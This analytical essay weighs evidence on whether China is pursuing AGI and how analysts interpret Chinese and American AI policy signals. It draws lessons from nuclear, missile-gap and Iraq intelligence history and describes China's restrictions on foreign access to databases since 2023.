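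CSET concludes that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously". Its best evidence is a comparison with the 2022 survey, which identified 20 organisations as pursuing AGI on the basis of their public statements. Of these, 17 appear in the 2023 collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, against 3.9 for all the Chinese institutions. Large universities publish more on everything, which explains some of the difference, but most of the 20 organisations were at least doing research on their stated goal.

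### A national goal or researchers' interests

The number of papers is much weaker evidence of a national goal. The team excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and other routine applications, so the collection cannot show how much of Chinese AI research is about general AI, and CSET says it was not meant to. The team also did not run the same searches for another country. American universities would surely have produced hundreds of papers on reasoning, memory and perception in five years without a government order to build AGI.

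Suppose an analyst would find such a collection with probability 0.95 if Beijing had made AGI a national goal, and 0.8 if only researchers were interested. These figures are made up, but the second must be high in a country with so many AI scientists. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an analyst who initially put the chance of a national goal at 50% should raise it only to 54%.

Money and institutions are better evidence. In October 2022 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) began hosting China's only national key laboratory of general AI. Beijing's city government had announced an innovation park for general AI a year earlier. A government that names a laboratory after general AI and pays for it probably wants general AI in some form, but a crash programme would involve much more than one laboratory and a park.

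The scientists also want different things. CSET lists ten authors with seven or more papers, including Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation. It describes Huang as a strong advocate of superintelligence. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng calls AGI an information-processing tool with broad uses, but he expects superintelligence to be less controllable and wants safety to come first. An analyst who only counted their papers would miss this difference.

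### Language models and robots

Many of China's best-known AI scientists doubt that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can lead to general AI by themselves. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects their public statements. Zhu Songchun, who directs BIGAI, said China's achievements in large language models were like climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie, who founded the company now called Z.ai, thought that developers could still gain a lot from larger models, but that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world".

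The team then looked for the same doubts in published research. Their searches found 78 papers, and the lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. From the remaining 63, the subject expert picked 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses that keep language models from becoming general. The report concludes that China is pursuing several routes to AGI with state support, and that this may give it an advantage over American companies that have committed to one.

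If that is right, an observer who counts chips could miss a project that needs few of them. But the 24 papers are weak evidence. Zhu is an author of six, and he founded his institute on the premise that large language models are a dead end. Several others are about making language models cheaper to adapt or better at specialised work, which someone confident in those models would also want to do.

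The official documents are better evidence, though they show a main route as well as alternatives. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued a plan for general AI with five items on technology, four on large language models and one on new paths, including brain-inspired AI and robots. The company Tang founded has since put much of its effort into language models, including GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested.

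In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues returned to robots in *China's Embodied AI*, which treats machines that learn by acting in the physical world as a path to AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, presents much the same activity as industrial policy. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) notes that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots the previous year and that carmakers were trying such robots on assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. China's latest five-year plan and a new US$138 billion national venture capital fund both make embodied AI a major priority.

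A government would pay for all this whether it agreed with Zhu about the route to AGI or wanted to sell robots. How the laboratories use the training data would be a better clue. Training robots mostly for particular jobs in particular factories would support Chan's reading, while pooling the data for one general system would support CSET's.

### The dispute over whether China seeks AGI

Chan told the committee in April 2026, "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". He thinks they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, medicine, education and government. He cites the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as evidence. But CSET describes the 2017 plan as China's announcement that it intends to build AGI. The plan is broad enough to support both readings, so it does little to settle the argument.

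AI Plus fits Chan's account better because it sets targets for adoption. According to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, AI devices, agents and applications are to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. DeepSeek's reported plan to use 160,000 Huawei chips for answering users rather than training models also fits. RAND's *Full Stack* supports the industrial reading too, but Chan co-wrote it, so RAND and Brookings are not independent sources here.

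Chan attributes China's priorities partly to shortages of chips and capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than US$53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend US$650 billion in 2026 alone. If Beijing is concentrating on adoption because it lacks the chips and capital to race, it may change its priorities once it has them. Chan's evidence is therefore stronger on Beijing's current aims than on what it would do with many more chips.

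Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University agrees with Chan about the present. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing while China pursues long-term development. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* adds that talk of a race obscures the party's old preoccupation with managing a society it regards as unstable.

Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, rejects the idea that China cares only about applications. NBC News's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* quotes her as saying that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government have long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, though she said this interest was mainly in smaller startups such as DeepSeek. Toner was the assigned critic for CSET's 2022 survey and its report on language models, so she is not a fully independent source. Chan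 also accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. Toner and Chan disagree less than their headlines suggest, and much of their disagreement is about whether "China" means its leaders, its scientists or its companies.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further in November 2024 and recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. CSET's studies don't provide that evidence even if one accepts them in full, because they describe work spread over 370 Chinese institutions, whereas a crash programme would concentrate money, chips and people in a few places. Qian, who criticised American reactions to DeepSeek, thinks that Americans often mistake single examples for the whole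 Chinese landscape.

The one Chinese programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is for making chips. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against American export controls, with a focus on semiconductors. Reuters found that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine. Outsiders have therefore learned about a large Chinese technology programme that included secret work, but they have not found a similar one for AGI, which is some evidence that none exists. That evidence would be stronger if an AGI project needed as many factories and suppliers as a chip industry does.

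According to public sources, Beijing wants powerful AI used throughout its economy and funds several lines of research into general AI, and some Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI. Nobody has published good evidence of a national crash programme.

### The Qiushi article and the laboratory leaders

In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development.

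A leadership that believes the warning of an intelligence explosion has reason both to fear one and to want to control the first. The article is therefore some evidence that senior people in Beijing take very powerful AI seriously, but little evidence of whether they would race, slow down or negotiate.

How much more likely depends partly on who was speaking. *Qiushi* publishes texts of very different rank, and a foreign newspaper could quote any of them as "*Qiushi*". One issue from 2026 opened with part of a speech that Xi had given in January to the Politburo, the party's top leadership, followed by signed articles by scholars, including one by Sun Maosong on language models (Manoj, *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition*). In May the journal carried an essay on AI competition by the head of a state research academy (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). Its economics editors also published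 a survey of Chinese AI with a research institute (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*).

The party journal's November warning about human survival probably shows that this view has become acceptable at a high level, because the editors are unlikely to print a warning that they expect the leadership to dislike. It may still reflect the journal's own view and not a change of policy. A speech by Xi on the same theme, followed by orders to ministries, would be much better evidence of policy.

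Leaders of Chinese AI labs have begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

These signals are easy to send, and they come from companies that compete for investors and staff. Z.ai also has to satisfy shareholders. But the statements help analysts know what to look for. If Z.ai reported next year that its models did a growing share of its research, with figures that auditors or former employees could contradict, an analyst would have something closer to an index. The statements also weaken the view that only American companies are trying to automate AI research, though they do not show that the Chinese state asked for any of this work.

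### Authority, audience and translation

An analyst who knows the outlet still has to check who signed a text and whether that person helps make policy. The Politburo holds study sessions at which an outside expert leads a discussion, and CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents, says these sessions can signal what senior leaders consider important. Yu notes that Xi has chaired two on AI. But a session doesn't show that leaders have made a decision, and one on AI may be about jobs or chips rather than AGI.

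Analysts often give lower-ranking texts too much weight. On 25 May 2026 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, published a long essay on AI and Chinese scholarship by the party secretary of Renmin University. Introvigne (2026), in *"Magnifica Humanitas" and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI*, treats it as the party setting an ideological line for officials and academics. That may be right, but one signed essay by a university official is not enough to establish it. An analyst could check whether ministers or later party documents repeat the essay's main phrases.

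In November, *Study Times* put another AI article on its front page, by Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think tank linked to China's intelligence services. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that Fu warned that technology was advancing faster than institutions and proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats. His position makes the article worth reading for what worries security officials, but it also gives him an interest in a larger security system, and the article reads partly as a request for one.

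**The intended audience** can change the meaning of a text. On 25 November 2026 the Chinese army's newspaper ran a commentary scolding Chinese officers. 中国军网's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026) complains that some units run new equipment with old habits, and that smart weapons without shared data or trained people are only ornaments. It also says that the forces have no choice but to strive to be first in military AI. An American who saw only that sentence might take it for a declaration of an AGI race, but the full text never mentions AGI.

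In his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think and how to keep algorithmic decisions safe. *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), an essay by two scholars from Zhejiang province in the Chinese newspaper 光明日报, quotes these questions and mentions the risk of losing control of AI, but is mainly about unequal access. The English-language Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* uses the questions to present China to foreigners as a responsible power. An analyst who found the questions in both articles would still have only one source, Xi.

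**Translation** causes errors that are harder to notice, because a wrong translation can still read well. The most important term in the dispute is 通用人工智能, literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Hannas and colleagues quote the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, as noting that the right English may be "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. A translator could render that as an instruction either to pursue AGI or to support products like ChatGPT.

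| Term | Milder reading | Stronger reading |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | AI with many uses | AI that matches people across most tasks |
| 智能爆发 (in *Qiushi*) | A burst of progress in AI | AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control |
| 安全 | Safety, such as preventing accidents | Security, including that of the state |
| "Super Intelligence" in US federal documents | Any AI | AI vastly better than people |

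The meaning of a number can change in translation too. The Vedomosti column first reports that AI must enter 90% of economic sectors by 2030, but later gives the target as 90% penetration across all sectors. China could meet the first target with one small trial in each of nine sectors out of ten, but the second would require most of the economy to use the technology.

Machine translation helps the few analysts who follow Chinese sources cover more of them. Anthropic's Claude translated the survey by Guo and colleagues into English, and the editors of the newsletter Sinocism corrected the translation. But if several agencies use the same translation, they may all repeat its mistakes and take their agreement for confirmation. When a warning depends on a particular term, an agency needs someone who can read the original and knows how Chinese officials have used the term before.

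### American statements as Beijing might read them

Chinese analysts face the same problems with American documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. A Chinese analyst who tracked the term in American documents would see its use rise sharply that autumn, although no laboratory had changed its work. Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, argued that changing the name did nothing about the technology's disappointing effect on productivity.

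Chinese readers can also find it hard to tell how much authority an American document has. The US-China Commission, which called for an AGI programme, is an official body, but Congress does not have to follow its advice. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites that call in arguing for more government involvement, and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. A copy is on the website of Prince William County, Virginia, where a hurried foreign reader might mistake it for a government plan. Beijing could also count the Commission's call and the later report as two separate signs of American intent, although the report partly repeats the call.

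American company leaders talk about superintelligence much more than American officials do. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on social media that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* makes clear that he was warning about loss of control and asking the industry to change course. Readers in Beijing could take the same words as a progress report from a company with the money to pursue superintelligence.

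Some Chinese writers already look for the motives behind American warnings about AI. In June 2026 Anthropic warned about AI that builds its own successors and called for a coordinated slowdown. *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*, from the Chinese technology site 天极网, points out that Anthropic had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing and, a few months earlier, had dropped its own promise to pause training. The article relays suspicions that the company wanted publicity or hoped to hold back its competitors. Checking for such motives is reasonable when a warning is easy to issue, but an analyst who dismissed every American warning on these grounds would also dismiss the sincere ones.

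American warnings also change on the way to Chinese readers. In September 2026 the Chinese newspaper Global Times relayed an Axios story about three worried Anthropic researchers, and the website Guangming Online republished it under a headline about a "doomsday warning". But the article itself, translated in Cowhig (2026), noted that the researchers were not describing an imminent threat of that kind. Someone who read only the headline would have come away with a different impression of the American position.

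The contrast between the two countries can also come from an editor. The English edition of *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, opens with an introduction in which the editor describes America's pursuit of superintelligence as "messianic" and China's approach as more pragmatic. Di himself forecasts that the American AI bubble will burst. An analyst who credited him with the whole introduction would be inventing a Chinese view of American intentions.

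Beijing can learn more from spending about American companies' intentions than about the American government's. OpenAI has said since 2018 that it intends to build AGI, and the industry's investments are far too large to be a pretence. There is therefore better evidence that leading American companies want AGI than that the American or Chinese government does. A Chinese official may still assume that Washington directs these companies, much as some Americans assume that Beijing directs DeepSeek.

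Chinese analysts can look to export controls, which cost American chipmakers sales, for evidence of the US government's own intentions. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai traces how the restrictions spread from chips to manufacturing equipment, design software and memory. It infers that Washington is now targeting the whole process by which China produces frontier AI, rather than particular products. It also argues that Trump's second term has brought a shift towards a contest for dominance of the world's AI ecosystem.

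The controls are costly, but their purpose is no clearer than that of Chinese robot factories. Washington might impose them to keep chips from the Chinese army, to protect a commercial lead or to reach AGI first. The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. The Fudan commentary contrasts that description with the growing range of technologies under control, and gives more weight to the growth.

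## What nuclear and missile history shows

Hannas and Chang think that public sources can reveal a good deal about a rival's science, and that a government will spy if its rival closes those sources. Both claims can be tested against four older cases, two on nuclear weapons, one on Soviet missiles and one on Iraq. Archives and official inquiries now show what observers believed at the time and, in most of these cases, how accurate they were.

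### Flyorov's letter

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. In 1942, while serving as a senior lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet physicists resume their research and build one too.

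He was right, and his evidence was good. Nuclear fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics since its discovery at the end of 1938, so he had good reason to expect new papers. Few physicists then had a commercial motive to withhold results, and the silence covered a whole field rather than one laboratory. American physicists and journal editors had agreed among themselves in 1940 to withhold papers on fission.

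But Moscow already had secret reports of large British and American projects. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* dates the first of these to shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The reports mattered because Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Soviet intelligence had also confirmed the Western work before Flyorov was recalled from the front in 1943.

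The missing papers therefore did not start the spying. Soviet intelligence had recruited agents in Britain during the 1930s for political reasons, and some of them were well placed when the British government began to pursue the bomb. The American papers did stop appearing in 1940, before the secret reports of 1941, as Hannas and Chang would predict, but these accounts contain no evidence that the missing papers led to the reports.

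Physicists' earlier published papers were also useful to Moscow. In a letter to the People's Commissar of Defence, Maslov (1941) used recent research, most of it published abroad, to argue that a chain reaction in uranium was possible and that the government should organise work on its military use. That April the Academy of Sciences' Radium Institute (1941) assessed related proposals by Maslov and his colleagues and called the practical use of nuclear energy "a more or less distant prospect". A Soviet physicist could propose a bomb using open journals, but his superiors could not learn from them that a rival had decided to build one.

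Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. According to an archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who led it, both the urging of Soviet scientists and the intelligence reports prompted the decision. Once the programme had started, the spies' material became much more useful than any warning. In March 1943 Kurchatov reviewed stolen British work and found that it favoured a method of separating uranium that Soviet physicists had rated lower, which he could not have learned from the journals Flyorov had read.

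### Alchian and the lithium shares

Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb and wanted to know which metal went into it. His colleagues in physics would not tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) quotes his later accounts of how he found out.

Alchian had a short list of candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up the producers of each in a government yearbook, which took him about ten minutes, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. If the government had chosen a metal, its producer could expect large orders, and people who knew or guessed this might already be buying the shares. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's share price had risen sharply. By his own account, Alchian circulated a paper at RAND in January 1954. Two days later his superiors told him to withdraw it. Newhard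 writes that they destroyed the paper, but Alchian remembered only putting it away.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb to use solid lithium fuel. Newhard repeated the study with prices from the *Wall Street Journal*. He left out companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse because they sold so many other products that orders for one metal would hardly affect their share prices.

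| Company | Metal | Two months before the test | Rest of 1954 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. of America | Lithium | +73% | +224% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | +10% | +49% | +64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +57% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +84% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | | +5% | +36% | +43% |

Lithium Corp. shares rose 48% in just over three weeks after the test and ended March up 28%. Newspapers at first reported only that the government had exploded an "atomic device", so most investors did not know until mid-March that it was a hydrogen bomb.

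These prices do not match Alchian's memory well. He recalled a rise from US$2 or US$3 in August 1953 to about US$13 in December. Newhard found a low of US$3.50 in September, US$5.125 at the end of the year, and US$13.125 only on 23 March. Alchian may have confused what he saw before the test with what happened afterwards, but his paper is lost, so nobody can check.

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, asked whether the rise in late 1953 was large enough to rule out chance. He used January to July 1953 to estimate the normal weekly return on each share, then added up how far the actual returns from August onwards departed from it:

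test statistic = total abnormal return ÷ (σ × √n)

Here σ is the usual variation in one week's return and n is the number of weeks. For Lithium Corp., σ was about 4.4 percentage points after adjusting for market movements. Over 16 weeks, chance alone would typically move the total return by 4.4 × √16, or about 18 points, so the share would have to beat its normal return by about 35 points to pass the usual 95% test.

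Lithium Corp. passed the simplest version of this test, which ignores the rest of the market, in mid-November and mostly kept passing until mid-December. When the test adjusted for the market, the company passed in only one week, although daily prices gave a longer run of passes. The result was also weaker when the period used to estimate normal returns ended in June instead of July. When Struby added prices from later in 1954 to that estimate, the evidence mostly disappeared until the end of March. He still thinks Alchian read the prices correctly, because a rise can matter economically without passing a statistical test.

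Lithium Corp. also had ordinary reasons to do well. Manufacturers wanted more lithium for greases and ceramics, and on 30 November the company reported nine-month profits of US$113,071, up from US$16,446 a year earlier. *Popular Science* had suggested in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called the metal "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named three producers, so by the end of that month an attentive reader could connect lithium to the bomb without looking at share prices.

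Alchian had to pick one metal from a short list, and a guess would have been right perhaps one time in four. Finding a secret project that nobody suspected would have been much harder. His case is still good evidence that scattered public data can reveal a detail that officials want to keep secret. Withdrawing the paper did not hide the prices, which anyone could read in the newspaper. It also kept little from the Soviet Union, which had tested its own lithium-fuelled bomb in August 1953.

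### Open Skies and the U-2

After the Second World War the Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and its police dealt harshly with citizens who talked to them. In the CIA study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird say that for most of the 1950s Western services had no secret military source with access to the Soviet missile programmes. Open channels also gave them little information.

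At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, called the proposal, known as Open Skies, a plan for espionage, and the Soviet government rejected it. American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union from very high altitude in July 1956.

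Eisenhower had approved the U-2 project in November 1954, eight months before he proposed Open Skies, so the Soviet rejection of that proposal did not prompt the project. The case still supports Hannas and Chang, because the United States built the aircraft in response to Soviet secrecy. Khrushchev could also reasonably suspect that Eisenhower meant to fly over the Soviet Union with or without permission.

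The U-2 photographed the main Soviet missile test ranges, including Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, but not most of the places where the Soviet army might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control, at the height of the argument over how many missiles the Soviets had.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. Khrushchev encouraged this belief, announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs.

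CIA analysts studied such statements with help from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's specialists in Soviet propaganda. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history from the early 1970s that the agency later declassified, records that a June 1959 paper accepted the claim of mass production as fact. The open-source work that Hannas and Chang admire therefore contributed to a false alarm, because the analysts believed a boast that Khrushchev could make whether or not it was true.

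Analysts had better evidence from the test range. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it could count only 15. It correctly concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

Analysts then looked for launch sites. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible. Comparisons with the American programme suggested that a large Soviet force would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale.

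The agencies drew opposite conclusions from this. The US Air Force thought that the sites existed and that American collection had missed them. In the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, Army intelligence objected that much of the evidence was negative and that ignoring it led to unrealistically high numbers. The agencies admitted there that they had too little direct evidence and had reasoned partly from Soviet strategic ideas and their own "sense of the tempo" of the programme. Their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers.

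The Air Force had an interest in higher estimates, since a larger threat would justify more bombers and missiles of its own. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest estimates. These were closer to the truth, but the two services would have had a reason to give low estimates even if they had been wrong.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. He was supposed to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected missile sites that did turn out to hold launchers, and the pictures might have ended the argument over Soviet missile numbers sooner. Khrushchev demanded an apology at the Paris summit two weeks later, and the meeting collapsed before it had properly begun. He may have expected little from it by then, because the Western powers had shown no sign of giving way over Berlin. Eisenhower also ended the flights,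 which had been his best source of intelligence on Soviet missiles.

The U-2's replacement came quickly, in August 1960, when the first fully successful CORONA spy satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. His report alone did not settle the matter, but new photographs over the summer supported it.

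In September 1961 the agencies issued a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares it with earlier forecasts and with the launcher count that analysts later established. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for a senior CIA official.

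| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
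| Later count | 4 | 91 |

The majority forecast of February 1960 for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The September 1961 estimate of launchers already in place was still too high, because the agencies allowed for sites they had not found. Their forecast for 1963 was good, and they could now base it on what they had seen. For the low figure, they assumed about ten working launchers and eight new complexes (six under construction and two about to start) with eight launchers each, which makes 74. For the high figure, they assumed 25 working launchers and twelve new complexes of the same size, which makes 121.

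Satellites had also improved the search. The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely ICBM areas. They had ruled out many suspected sites and found two complexes that nobody had suspected. Bird and Bird describe the problem as proving a negative, because only a search of every likely area could show that a large force did not exist.

The analysts' main mistake had been about Soviet intentions. They saw the Soviet Union repeatedly testing its first ICBM and assumed that it would deploy that missile widely. But the missile was cumbersome and could not stay fuelled for long. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model. Public sources gave no hint of that decision, and years of test data had made wide deployment seem likely.

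In this case spying corrected a false alarm. America was ahead by 1961, but the fear of a Soviet lead had already helped persuade Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Secret photography did less political damage once it was done from orbit, and in the arms control agreements of 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They had eventually accepted something close to Open Skies, but only after both could photograph the other's territory without permission.

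### Iraq after the inspectors left

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq to find and destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. They gave outsiders regular information about places that satellites could not see into. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the charge harder to dismiss. If a government uses agreed disclosure as cover for espionage, its rival has a good reason to refuse further inspections.

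American spying on Iraq did not improve after the inspectors left. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the United States had no human source in Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes after 1998. Analysts had relied on the inspectors and had not prepared for their departure. Afterwards they used old findings, exiles' stories and inferences from Iraq's purchases.

Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who made up a story about having worked on mobile laboratories. German intelligence passed on his reports but would not let American officers question him properly. In October 2002 the American agencies nevertheless judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003. The American-led survey group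 that searched the country found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Physical evidence misled the analysts as well. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets, and the experts were right. Satellite photographs seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that part of the apparent increase may have come from satellites photographing the sites more often.

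Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that it found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. Agreed access had produced a better answer in less than four months than observation from outside had in four years, but the American government had largely made up its mind by then.

During the missile gap, satellite pictures and a well-placed agent supported each other. In Iraq, secret collection relied on a fabricator whom the Americans could not question and on guesses based on Iraqi purchases. The secret-collection view depends on sources like those in the missile gap, and a government cannot count on having them when its open channels close. The Iraq case also supports only half of Hannas and Chang's prediction. Losing its open channels made Washington want secrets more, but the United States still failed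 to recruit anyone who knew them.

### What carries over to AI

Of the older intelligence methods, those for finding hidden sites apply best to AI. Large data centres, like missile complexes, take many months to build and need a great deal of equipment, so repeatedly photographing all the likely areas has a fair chance of finding them. But as with the Iraqi photographs, more searching can be mistaken for more activity. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, for example, has grown partly because its researchers have searched harder, and not only because of new construction. Finding a data centre also reveals less than finding a missile launcher, because a data centre can have many purposes.

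Flyorov's inference works poorly for AI, because researchers now have commercial reasons to stop publishing. A rival may also keep quiet to hide weakness. Khrushchev's secrecy hid how few missiles he had, and Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, let others wonder about his weapons partly because he feared Iran. American and Chinese analysts who see a laboratory in the other country stop publishing should consider that it may have fallen behind.

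Newhard suggests that careful study of foreign stock exchanges could reveal other governments' secret projects. This might work for AI if a small listed company supplied something that only a secret project needed. It would work poorly for Nvidia or Huawei's larger suppliers, for the same reason that Newhard left out DuPont. Laws against insider trading, which were weak in 1954, may also keep some useful information out of share prices.

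Spying on AI threatens the victim more than spying on missiles did, because an intruder in an AI laboratory may be able to copy the model itself. When Penkovsky handed over about 5,000 pages of Soviet documents, the Soviet Union still had sole possession of its missiles.

The largest difference is that nuclear weapons and missiles have to pass a physical test that outsiders can detect. Weather stations in Tokyo picked up shock waves from American nuclear tests at Bikini, more than 2,400 miles away. The United States used radar and listening posts to count Soviet missile launches even when nobody knew where the finished missiles were. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union exploded one that August, and an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it within days, so the government soon learned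 that the forecast was four years out.

A developer could reach AGI without any such event, and outsiders might learn of it only when the developer chose to tell them.

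## How sources have closed in China and the United States since 2023

In March 2023, foreign universities learned that they would soon lose access to part of a Chinese academic database. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published the same month, omitted the model's size, training data and training compute. Both countries have closed more sources since, though many Chinese laboratories still publish their models' weights and American companies still sell access to most of their best models. If Hannas and Chang are right, these closures should have led to more spying.

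### China's databases and company registers

China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is an online library thought to hold more than 90% of the scholarly publications produced in China. From 1 April 2023 it stopped foreign users from reading theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and the national census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Foreign users could still read the journals. Losing the theses makes Chinese AI harder to study, because Hannas and Chang's team had judged from the titles that theses were richer in relevant work. The loss has less effect on the study of the leading laboratories, which publish much of their research in English.

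Company data became harder to get at about the same time. The financial data provider Wind Information stopped giving overseas clients detailed figures on Chinese companies. The company register Tianyancha became inaccessible outside mainland China, and its competitor Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* notes that American official reports had cited Qichacha on subjects such as China's space programme. Registers like these can also show who owns a data centre or a firm that deals in chips.

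The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing acted partly because studies by American think tanks had alarmed senior officials. Bloomberg's summary of the report named one of the studies, CSET's *Silicon Twist* of June 2022. CSET used thousands of purchasing records to find out how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips, and described how Washington could stop it. Beijing could therefore see lawful reading of its public records as directly helping American export controls.

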